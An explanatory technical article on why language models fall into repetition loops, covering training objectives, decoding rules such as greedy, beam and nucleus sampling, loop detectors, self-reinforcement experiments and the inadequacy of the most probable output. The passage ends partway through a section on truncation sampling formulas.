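# Degenerate repetition in language models and what it reveals about training objectives

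## How a language model writes and what counts as a loop

Degenerate repetition is a failure of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model writes a word, a sentence or a line of reasoning and then repeats it, often until it reaches its length limit. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) give an example in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the opening of a news story about a herd of unicorns in the Andes. The continuation names the university behind the discovery and then keeps repeating the name: "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México/Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México/".

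Newer models still do this. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, to list the 88 constellations in alphabetical order. In one answer, the first 47 entries were mostly right, but every entry from 48 to 88 read "Volans". The model fell into repetition in seven of eight attempts at that prompt.

People almost never write text that loops, yet language models learn from text that people wrote. Researchers have blamed the loops on the rule that picks words from the model's probabilities, the training objective, the training data and copying circuits inside the network. Weighing these explanations requires some knowledge of how a model produces text.

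### Probabilities, and the rule that turns them into text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and feeds the longer text back in. Such a model is autoregressive: each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model itself wrote a moment ago. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

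$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training sets these probabilities. Developers take a large body of human-written text and adjust the model's parameters, θ, so that the token that actually came next gets as much probability as possible. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, write the quantity to minimize as a sum of negative log probabilities, which for one training text is

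$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A term is zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training with this formula is called likelihood training. The formula scores one next token at a time, not a whole piece of writing. The preceding tokens always come from the training text, not from the model's own output.

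Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which puts the same quantity on a more readable scale. If a model gives the four actual tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, meaning the model was on average as unsure as if it faced four equally probable tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction when the text is human-written, but for the model's own output it means only that the text was predictable to the model. Loops are extremely predictable. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.38 for human text and 1.50 for text built by always taking the most probable token.

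The model supplies a probability distribution over the next token, and a separate decoding rule chooses which token to write. The same model can therefore produce very different prose under two rules. Suppose a model has read "She opened the" and gives "door" a probability of 0.5, "window" 0.3 and "letter" 0.2.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it writes "door" every time. Beam search keeps several partial texts and compares their total probabilities. If it keeps two, it keeps "door" and "window" after the first step. Suppose the best next token after "door" has probability 0.4 and the best one after "window" has 0.8. The totals are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so beam search ranks the text starting with "window" higher, though greedy decoding discarded it at the first step.

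Sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, changes these probabilities before the draw. The software divides the model's raw scores by T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 65.8% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
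| window | 23.7% | 30.0% | 32.2% |
| letter | 10.5% | 20.0% | 26.3% |

As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "door" approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Other rules, such as nucleus sampling, exclude the least probable tokens before drawing one.

Decoding picks one token at a time and, as Sebastian Raschka points out in an explainer, doesn't check for paragraph-level repetition. Raschka also lists ordinary software bugs that produce endless text. The code may feed back the original prompt without the newest token, or it may check for the wrong end-of-turn token and so never stop. Loops caused by these bugs aren't evidence about training, so anyone studying other loops has to rule them out first.

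### What counts as degenerate repetition

Ordinary writing often repeats itself. In the Wikipedia articles that Welleck and colleagues used, 49% of words had already appeared in the previous 128 words. Names recur, programs reuse variables, and tables repeat units, so degenerate repetition can't be defined by counting repeats. It is repetition that serves no purpose in the text and that a human writer would not produce. A loop is the extreme form, in which the model repeats the same span over and over, often until it reaches the length limit.

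Text often needs repetition, and suppressing it can introduce errors. Lazaridis and colleagues tested a repetition penalty, a setting that lowers the probability of tokens the text already contains, on the Gemma 4 E4B model. At a strong setting, 22 of 30 attempts at one Rust program ran to the maximum length as their syntax broke down. Because the model had already used the real command `writeln!`, the penalty made that command less likely, and the model invented `writable!` instead. The penalty also changed the refusal "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". Because repetition is sometimes correct, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a paper on blocking loops during sampling, includes test prompts that require it, such as a request to copy a passage exactly.

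A definition of a loop also has to allow for the repetition in normal speech. The labeling instructions in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) classify "I I I" in the middle of a sentence as human hesitation, but a retelling of Cinderella that keeps returning to her cruel father as a machine fault. The television captioning system in *CAST* (2026) flags a possible loop only when a phrase recurs at least six times in a row, so that a speaker's "no no no" is kept.

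The repeated unit varies. Welleck and colleagues show models repeating a word ("Portuguese, Portuguese"), a sentence ("We're going to crash"), or a structure, where a template recurs with slightly different contents, as when a basketball player "was named" to one team after another on ever later dates. The constellation list is also structural repetition, since its numbering advances while the answer stays the same. *Code Copycat Conundrum* (2025) distinguishes repeated characters, statements and blocks in generated programs.

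Bland text is a different problem from repetition, although people often complain of both in the same models. When Welleck and colleagues took the most probable next word at every position of a held-out text, they got about 11,600 distinct words, compared with 18,900 in the human original. A writer could use only that smaller set of common words without ever repeating a phrase.

Overused phrases are a separate case because they show up only across many outputs. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 article by Liquid AI, a company that trains small models, mentions "delve" and "testament". Either word may occur only once in a given answer and still be far too common overall. Detecting this overuse requires a measure such as Self-BLEU, which Holtzman and colleagues used to score each output by its overlap with the others.

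Reasoning that returns to the same ideas in different words is closer to a loop. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it excessive reflection, meaning that the model keeps reconsidering the same issues after useful progress has stopped. They reserve "persistent looping" for identical content that never ends on its own. The vocabulary is unsettled. Liquid AI uses "doom loop" for verbatim repetition, while Lazaridis and colleagues use "doom looping" for the rephrasing kind. It seems best to keep the word "loop" for a repeated span of text and to describe a repeated idea in other terms, even though one can turn into the other within a single answer.

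A song's chorus repeats word for word, but this isn't degenerate because the repetition has a purpose and songwriters write this way. A 180-word song might use a 30-word chorus three times, for example. If a model goes on to write the same chorus a fortieth time, the output has become a loop because the copies run one after another with nothing in between.

A proof that restates a lemma is harder to classify. Restating the lemma just before using it helps the reader, but restating it again and again without drawing anything from it is a failure. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) prints a trace of this failure, in which a small model working on a competition problem about sorted pairs of letters keeps returning to the fact that each word is a sorted pair. The two cases can look identical when the lemma is stated for the second time, and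 only the text that follows distinguishes them.

So the definition often works only in hindsight. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) defines a response as degenerate if it enters a repetitive pattern that persists until the token budget runs out, so a response can be judged only once it has ended. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, labeled the responses that had hit the limit. Human reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of its "degenerate" labels but kept its starting point for the loop in only 74% to 92% of the confirmed responses. It is apparently easier to agree on whether a text loops than on where the loop begins. The paper's definition also misses any loop that the model eventually escapes.

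### Measures and detectors

The usual measure is the repetition rate, rep-n, which Welleck and colleagues call seq-rep-n. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, and the rate is the share of them that duplicate another one in the text:

$$\text{rep-}n = 1-\frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

If each word counts as one token, the ten words "we are going to crash we are going to crash" contain seven four-word sequences. Five are distinct, because the last two repeat the first two, so rep-4 is 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29. The phrase "we are going to crash" scores 0 when written once and 0.95 when written twenty times in a row.

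The measure works well as an average over many texts. Welleck and colleagues found a rep-4 of 0.442 for a model's greedy continuations of Wikipedia passages and 0.006 for the human text. On a single text, the score can be high for acceptable repetition or low for a loop. The song described above scores about 0.31 if only the chorus repeats, while the plainly degenerate basketball passage scored 0.277. The constellation list could even score 0 if each number, period, name and semicolon counts as one token, because every four-token sequence would contain a new number. A larger n misses more loops that vary in this way, and a smaller n counts more ordinary phrasing as repetition.

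Rep-n also doesn't measure where the repeats fall. Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as stuck in a loop if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated at least three times in a row. Only 0.28% of human passages met that test, so it gives few false positives on short prose. It misses loops that stop before the end of the text and repeated templates whose contents change.

Long outputs need stricter rules, since a model that writes tens of thousands of tokens about one problem will reuse many expressions without looping. Pipis and colleagues flag a response if some 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times. When they tried a looser rule, a 10-token sequence appearing 10 times, the measured looping rate of QwQ-32B under greedy decoding rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a calculation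 that repeatedly used the expression (33/(2√14))y. Smaller changes to the thresholds did not change the ranking of the models, but looping rates from two papers are hard to compare unless the detectors match, even for the same model.

The strict rule misses text that repeats the same ideas in different words, and it also misses long cycles. A block of 2,000 tokens would need more than 38,000 tokens to appear twenty times, and Pipis and colleagues limited their reasoning models to about 30,000.

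Liquid AI's detector triggers much sooner. It looks for a section that repeats at least four times, over at least 60 characters. Lazaridis and colleagues checked this rule against human readers on 81 outputs, mostly lists of facts. The readers found repetition in 44. The rule caught 26 of those and raised one false alarm, over a long row of separator characters. Of the 18 it missed, 12 were lists whose entries had come to repeat one answer, and six were long blocks that recurred far apart. Their own detector, which strips the list numbers before comparing lines, caught 36 but raised five false alarms. They chose the sample partly based on detector results, so these rates do not carry over to everyday output. The readers initially disagreed on 12 of the 81 outputs, which limits how well any rule can do.

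Some detectors measure how repetitive the text is instead of searching for a particular repeated span. *LoopGuard* (2026) checks whether fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct and how far a lossless compression program can shrink the text. Compression detects repeats that are far apart, but when either measure is taken over a whole answer, a short loop at the end of otherwise normal text barely changes it. *LZ Penalty* (2025) combines a search for exact repeats with a language model judge, GPT-4o, which is told not to count "merely repetitive" text. Such a judge can consider the purpose of the repetition, which n-gram counts cannot, but it also makes mistakes, so people still have to check some of its verdicts.

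## How a loop sustains itself

A model that has just repeated a sentence is more likely to repeat it again. Suppose it has written "I love oranges." and starts its next sentence with "I love". The text now contains an earlier "I love" followed by "oranges", so the model gives "oranges" a higher probability than it did the first time. If it writes "oranges" again, it will have two earlier examples to copy in the next sentence. Researchers call this feedback self-reinforcement. Only the input text changes during this process, not the model's parameters.

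### The repeated-sentence experiment

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 16-layer model with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, which contains over 100 million words from Wikipedia articles. They then took 1,000 sentences from held-out Wikipedia articles, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 made of random tokens. They fed the model each sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. Because they supplied the repetition themselves rather than waiting for the model to loop, they could test sentences it would hardly have written itself, such as one beginning "fría backed rounds Manganiello".

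They calculated three measures for each copy:

- The average token probability is the mean probability of the tokens in that copy.
- The rate of increased probability is the share of tokens that are more probable in that copy than in the original sentence.
- The winner rate is the share of tokens that have become more probable and are also the model's top choice at that point. Greedy decoding would write these tokens.

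For example, suppose the tokens of a four-token sentence have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 the first time it appears and 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 when it repeats. The average rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the rate of increased probability is 75%. If the model's top choice at the first position is a different token, the winner rate is 50%.

More than 90% of token probabilities rose when the text contained just one earlier copy, even in the nonsense strings. All three measures kept rising with further copies and then leveled off. They rose faster for sentences from Wikipedia and books, which were more probable to begin with, and reached high values within a few repetitions. Xu and colleagues also split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, and the more probable groups also ended higher. Greedy decoding tends to produce probable sentences, which are the ones that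 reinforce themselves most.

Only about 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the sentence before them, so the model can't have learned the habit by imitating many such cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned the shortcut of copying what followed an earlier passage when the current words match it. The shortcut often works in ordinary text, where names and set phrases recur, and later research traces it to attention circuits called induction heads. The experiment shows only that the probabilities rise, and Xu and colleagues left the deeper reasons to future work.

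### The effect in newer models

The 2022 model was small and trained only on Wikipedia, but self-reinforcement also appears in much more capable models. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, repeated English and Chinese sentences up to 200 times in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. The probability that a token would continue the loop rose steeply over the first few copies and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the odds in favor of a typical token continuing the loop were about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B and more than 60 million to 1 in Gemma-2-9B. In three models, the probability dipped slightly after 60 to 110 copies.

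Speech models show something similar. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested two models that listen and talk at the same time. It inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more repeats in both models. In one of them, PersonaPlex, the word that would dominate a loop was becoming more frequent before the loop began.

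### The arithmetic of escape

At each cycle, a sampled loop has some chance of ending because the model draws a different token. If the chance of leaving during cycle *j* is $e_j$, the probability that the loop survives *m* cycles is

$$P(\text{survive } m \text{ cycles})=(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_m)$$

If a model has a constant 10% chance of leaving a loop each cycle, about 12% of loops (0.9²⁰) survive 20 cycles, and every loop ends eventually. Self-reinforcement shrinks the chance of leaving as copies accumulate. If that chance starts at 10% and halves each cycle, the fraction of loops that survive is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which levels off at about 81%, so that share of loops never ends.

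| Chance of leaving per cycle | Survive 5 cycles | Survive 20 cycles | Survive 100 cycles | Never end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 10%, then 10%/2, 10%/3, 10%/4 … | 79% | 69% | 59% | 0% |
| 10%, then 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 82% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Chen and Wang prove the general rule for sampling that adjusts only the temperature. A loop has a nonzero chance of lasting forever exactly when the chances of leaving add up to a finite number. In the middle row the sum grows without limit, so those loops have no chance of lasting forever, but more than half are still running after 100 cycles. In the bottom row the chances add up to 20%, and more than three quarters of all escapes happen in the first two cycles.

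Real models don't follow any of these rows exactly. Chen and Wang calculated the chance that, after 200 repetitions, a model sampling from its unmodified probabilities would leave the loop during the next copy. The median was about 10% for Llama-3.2-3B and about 1 in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B. If those rates stayed constant, the Llama loop would last nine more copies on average and the Qwen loop about 6,300, which is beyond most length limits. A loop can use up the whole token budget even when every step offers some chance of leaving. When Qwen3-4B generated lists, tables and similar outputs at temperature 0.6, with no tokens excluded from sampling, 53 of 360 outputs looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit.

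When tokens are sampled, a single uncertain token can also end a loop. Chen and Wang tested this with three copies of a sentence already in the text and nucleus sampling limited to the top 90% of probability. Gemma-2-9B was nearly certain about the typical token, but its average probability of staying in the loop to the end of the measured run was 0.1%, compared with 70% for Qwen3-8B. Greedy decoding can't leave the loop once every token in the repeated span is the model's top choice, so the winner rate is the more relevant measure there.

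### DITTO: training the probabilities to fall

Xu and colleagues used their findings to design a training method, DITTO, that teaches a model to make each further copy less probable. They take a sentence from the training text and repeat it until it fills the model's maximum input, 1,536 tokens in their main experiment. For each token in a repeated copy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\left(1-\left|p_n-\lambda\,p_{n-1}\right|\right)$$

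Here $p_n$ is the token's probability in copy *n*, $p_{n-1}$ is its probability one copy earlier, and λ is a decay factor. The loss is zero when $p_n$ equals λ times $p_{n-1}$. With λ = 0.5, a probability of 0.8 in one copy should fall to 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after that. Training treats $p_{n-1}$ as a fixed number, so it can't reduce the loss by changing the earlier probability.

The absolute value also penalizes a probability that falls too far below the target. When Xu and colleagues penalized only probabilities above the target, the model learned to cut them almost to zero after one copy. That made its writing worse, probably because ordinary text needs some repetition. To preserve normal language skills, they split the 10,000 steps of additional training equally between the artificial repeated text and ordinary likelihood training.

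They compared the result with the original model and with unlikelihood training, a method from Welleck and colleagues that directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens. All the models in this table used greedy decoding to write 100-word continuations of Wikipedia passages. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of model texts resembles human text, on a scale from 0 to 1 (higher is better).

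| Text | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood training (token and sequence) | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

DITTO cut repeated sentences by about four fifths while slightly improving perplexity. Under greedy decoding, human judges preferred its text to the original model's in 84% of comparisons. The gains were smaller with nucleus sampling because the original model's sampled text already repeated about as many four-word sequences as human text. Judges preferred DITTO in 65% of those comparisons, and MAUVE rose only from 0.94 to 0.96.

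The learned decay also has a limited range. When Xu and colleagues trained with repeated text only 150 tokens long, the probabilities stayed low over short spans but gradually rose again over longer ones. A model that writes tens of thousands of tokens might therefore need very long training examples, much longer than those in the 2022 experiments.

### What starts a loop and what keeps it going

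Unlikelihood training produced far less repetition than DITTO but didn't remove self-reinforcement. When Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to models trained with unlikelihood, the sentences' probabilities still rose almost steadily with each copy. DITTO made these probabilities fall, but 22% of the four-word sequences in the text it generated with greedy decoding were still repeats. Starting a loop and staying in it are evidently separate problems, and a treatment for one may do little for the other.

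In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, a paper on models with some parameters removed to save computing power, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used an intact Llama model to test how much a loop depends on how it starts. They found where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens there using the model's two most probable candidates, and let the model continue. The share of degenerate texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under sampling. The greedy result is easier to interpret, because a fresh random draw could have avoided many of the sampled loops without any edit. About two in five of the greedy loops still came back, which suggests that the surrounding text can lead to a loop in more than one way.

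Lee and colleagues summarize the distinction in a formula. The probability of a degenerate text is at most

$$R\cdot\rho^{\,\ell}$$

where *R* is the chance of entering a loop, ρ is the highest chance of staying in it for one more step, and ℓ is the number of steps before the text counts as degenerate. Halving *R* halves this limit. Small changes in ρ matter much more: over 100 steps, lowering it from 0.99 to 0.97 reduces $\rho^{\ell}$ from 37% to 5%. But the formula describes the model's situation by its last few tokens alone, which look the same after three copies as after fifty. Since self-reinforcement depends on the number of copies, ρ has to cover the worst case, and when that is close to 1 the limit says little.

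Loops that start differently can become alike. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave short pieces of human-written text to Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, and greedy decoding produced loops in 82% of cases. They then gave the model two copies of the repeated span from each loop, without the text that had preceded it. The model continued the same loop with or without the original text. Its confidence was high from the start in the natural loops but low at first when the researchers had supplied the copies. After a few cycles, it was close to certain in both cases. Some of the initial difference comes from selection, because the natural cases included only spans that the model had already repeated.

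Sampling also became less effective as Mahaut and Franzon added copies to the prompt. In the natural loops, sampling often changed which words repeated without stopping the repetition. The best time to prevent a loop is during its first few cycles.

In reasoning models, loops often start when the model gets stuck on a problem. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes two patterns. A model that can't find a solution may keep making new attempts, with many sentences starting with "But" or "Wait", until the sentences become identical. In a long calculation, the model may instead repeat the same digits indefinitely, as in 0.0000. In both cases, the model's uncertainty about the next token drops sharply when the loop begins, and its attention shifts toward the recent copies. The evidence on how loops persist is more direct than the evidence on what causes them, because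 Duan and colleagues compared looping and normal responses but didn't create or remove an impasse to see whether a loop followed.

Pipis and colleagues make a similar distinction, attributing the start of many reasoning loops to errors in what the model learned and describing its growing confidence in repeated text as a catalyst. On that account, self-reinforcement can turn a brief stall into an endless one, but it doesn't explain why the model stalled on that problem.

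### Loops as attractors

Some researchers describe a persistent loop as an attractor, a term from physics and mathematics. A dynamical system has a state and a rule that produces the next state from the current one. An attractor is a set of states that the system moves toward and then stays in, as a swinging pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point. A language model's text never returns exactly to an earlier state, because it keeps getting longer, but the model's predictions can settle into a cycle. Duan and colleagues observed this in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. As a loop continued, the model's internal activity for the same token in successive copies of the repeated text became almost identical.

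Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) measure the collapse in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*. At every position in a text, they record the logarithms of the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which gives one point in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions. They count the share of pairs of points that lie within a distance ε of each other, $S(\varepsilon)$, and look at how fast it shrinks as ε does:

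$$S(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{d}$$

The exponent *d* is the correlation dimension. Halving the distance halves the number of close pairs when points are spread along a line, so *d* is 1, and quarters it when they are spread over a flat surface, so *d* is 2. Encyclopedia articles had an average dimension of 6.27, compared with 1.83 for plainly repetitive text. The low value means the predictions keep returning to a small set of nearly identical states.

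A low dimension isn't unique to loops. In a test using deliberately bad answers written by GPT-4o, repetitive ones scored 3.80 and incoherent ones 3.96, compared with 5.04 for normal answers. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also describe the collapse as generally irreversible, but they measured the texts and did not test attempts to escape. Chen and Wang's escape rates suggest a weaker claim, that whether the attractor traps the text depends on both the model and the decoding rule. With plain sampling, the text always has some chance of leaving a loop, and in some models that chance is fairly high.

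The same description fits systems that don't accumulate copies. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model paraphrases a text and then keeps paraphrasing the result, the versions settle into a repeating cycle. Switching between prompts or models disturbed the cycle only slightly. A 2026 paper, *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, finds a repetition attractor in models that refine a whole text over many rounds instead of writing it token by token. These models also process their own output, since each round takes the previous estimate of the text as input.

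A test for an attractor has to disturb the system and then follow it long enough to see whether it returns. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) therefore separates a brief switch from a persistent escape. A model that writes one new sentence and then goes back to the old one has switched but is still in the loop.

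## Why the most probable text repeats and what sampling changes

A model's most probable text can be repetitive even if the model contains no errors. Imagine a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and a perfect model of it. The most probable run of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular run with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than that. But there are about 17 trillion different runs with exactly ten tails, and their total probability is

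$$\binom{100}{10}\,(0.9)^{90}\,(0.1)^{10}\approx 0.13$$

About 94% of runs contain between 5 and 15 tails. Greedy decoding would produce 100 heads in a row, which would seem very strange to someone who had watched the coin.

The most probable single outcome is called the mode. Information theory has a different term, "typical", for the outcomes that a source usually produces. The definition uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability, and entropy, the average surprisal to expect from the source. A run of *T* tosses, *y*, is typical if its average surprisal is within a small distance ε of the entropy *H*:

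$$\left|\,-\frac{\log p(y)}{T}-H\,\right|<\varepsilon$$

For this coin, *H* is 0.47 bits per toss. A run with ten tails also averages 0.47 bits per toss, while a run of all heads averages only 0.15. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point using a coin with 60% heads. It also restates a standard theorem that typical runs together have nearly all the probability once the runs are long enough.

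Coin flips are independent, whereas repetition in a language model's text makes further repetition more likely. The coin example shows only that a model isn't necessarily faulty because its most probable text is repetitive. A fairer test is to sample from the model's unmodified probabilities and check whether the samples loop more often than human text.

### GPT-2 under different decoding rules

Holtzman and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-2 Large. They gave the model the openings of web documents, each up to 40 tokens long, and had it write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens under each decoding rule. The repetition column below shows the share of passages that ended in a loop.

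| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetition | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Sampling, nothing excluded | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| 640 most probable tokens | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
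| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

HUSE measures how hard it is to tell model text from human text. A classifier tries to separate the two using the probability the model gives each text and people's ratings of how typical it seems, and a higher score means the classifier fails more often. Nucleus sampling scored highest, but in a slightly altered form. Sampling rules that exclude tokens scored close to 0 at first, even though people preferred their text, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed in 10% of the model's original probabilities when they generated text for this measure.

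Unmodified sampling produced loops no more often than human writing does, so the 74% rate under greedy decoding comes from always choosing the most probable token. But the unmodified samples were often incoherent. One continuation of a news story about stranded whales moved on to seabirds and a migration of "umidauda", a word the model had made up. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together have a meaningful chance of being picked. If tokens that make no sense have a combined probability of 2% at every step, a passage of 200 tokens has a 98% chance of containing at least one of them, and the model then continues from it.

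Beam search seems to loop less than greedy decoding partly because wider beams produced shorter passages, which left less room for a loop. When the search kept 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 Large stopped immediately and wrote nothing.

A more thorough search wouldn't have fixed this. On average, the model assigned much lower probability to people's words than to the words beam search chose, so a search that found even more probable text would have moved further from human writing. Holtzman and colleagues suggested that this is because people avoid stating the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice described in his maxims of conversation. A writer who made every word as predictable as possible would tell the reader nothing. They concluded that larger models trained to predict one word at a time were unlikely to solve the problem.

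Grice's principle may well describe how people write, but it isn't needed to explain the table. A series of coin flips almost never produces its most probable run either, and no intent to inform is involved. The prediction about larger models has held up only in part. When Chen and Wang gave the same prompts to two newer models with the same sampling settings, the 4-billion-parameter model looped in 15.6% of outputs and the 35-billion-parameter model in 4.5%, though the models may differ in more than size.

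At least one newer model fails the test that GPT-2 passed. When Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B generate lists, tables and other structured text, 24 of its 360 outputs looped to the length limit even at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. The model's own probabilities were enough to sustain those loops. The two results don't show which stage of training made the difference, because GPT-2's passages were too short to reveal loops that start after 200 tokens, and Qwen3-4B has had further training to follow instructions and reason.

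### Empty translations

Machine translation offers a stranger example of a bad mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a program guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation. Every added token lowers a translation's total probability, so the program can discard a partial translation as soon as it becomes less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it with an English-to-German model on 2,169 news sentences.

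For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. Ordinary beam search, which kept ten partial translations at a time, scored higher, at 30.3, because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

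An empty translation can be a model's most probable output. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, so its total probability is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. If the model assigns a 0.01% probability to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more probable than this one, and it may be more probable than every other good translation too. Yet it would appear in only one of every 10,000 samples on average.

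Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a fault in the model. When they required each translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were still far too short, which suggests a general bias toward short output. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) instead blamed the search for the mode. They trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 unmodified samples for each sentence. Depending on the language pair, between 7% and 29% of held-out sentences from the training data produced at least one empty translation. For those sentences, only about 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty on average.

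The samples also resembled human translations fairly closely in length and in how often words and word pairs occurred. Beam search output matched human translations less closely and was usually too short. Eikema and Aziz call this the inadequacy of the mode. They argue that a fault in a model's most probable output is weak evidence about the model as a whole, because that output may have almost none of the total probability.

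Individual samples were still worse translations than beam search output. On the test sets, they averaged 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, compared with 28.6 for beam search. Eikema and Aziz therefore drew 30 samples and chose the one most similar on average to the other 29. This method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, scored 28.8, matching beam search without searching for probable text.

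Their results make a strong case against judging a model by its mode, but the model still has a fault. It produces an empty translation once in every thousand sentences, which a human translator would not do. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that critics should look at the whole distribution, then examines what causes bad modes.

*If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) proposes that beam search works as well as it does because it favors text that spreads information evenly. Linguists have suggested that speakers do the same, for example by including the optional "that" in "the family that you cook for" so that no single word carries too much information. An empty translation is extremely uneven because its only token, the end-of-text token, is very improbable at that point. Beam search rarely keeps such an improbable token,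 even when it would lead to a higher total probability.

Meister and colleagues tested the idea by penalizing uneven or high surprisal during the search. On English–French translation, widening the beam from 5 to 500 partial translations reduced BLEU from 36.4 to 14.7 without the penalty, but the score stayed near 36 with it.

Evenly spread surprisal can't explain good writing in general, though, because an established loop is also very even, with every token's surprisal close to zero. Holtzman and colleagues plotted the probability of each word and found that it rose and fell sharply in a human passage but stayed near 1 in beam search text. In translation, the source sentence largely fixes how much information the output must carry, leaving only the choice of how to spread it. A story or an essay has no such requirement, so text can satisfy a preference for evenness without adding new information.

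### Rules that exclude tokens

Most sampling rules in use try to avoid both loops and nonsense. They exclude some tokens, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and draw from those. This is called truncation, and the rules differ in which tokens they keep:

- **Top-k sampling** keeps the *k* most probable tokens.
- **Nucleus sampling**, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.
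- **Min-p sampling** keeps each token whose probability is at least a fraction β of the top token's probability.
- **Locally typical sampling** ranks tokens by how far their surprisal lies from the entropy of the next-token distribution. It starts with the closest and keeps adding tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen value τ.

In symbols, the sets of tokens that the first three rules keep are

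$$V_k=\text{the }k\text{ most probable tokens}$$

$$V_p=\text{the smallest set with }\sum_{v\in V_p}p(v)\ge p$$

$$V_\beta=\{v:\ p(v)\ge\beta\,\max_w p(w)\}$$

Locally typical sampling ranks tokens by the distance that *Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025) writes as

$$D(v)=\left|-\log p(v)-H\right|$$

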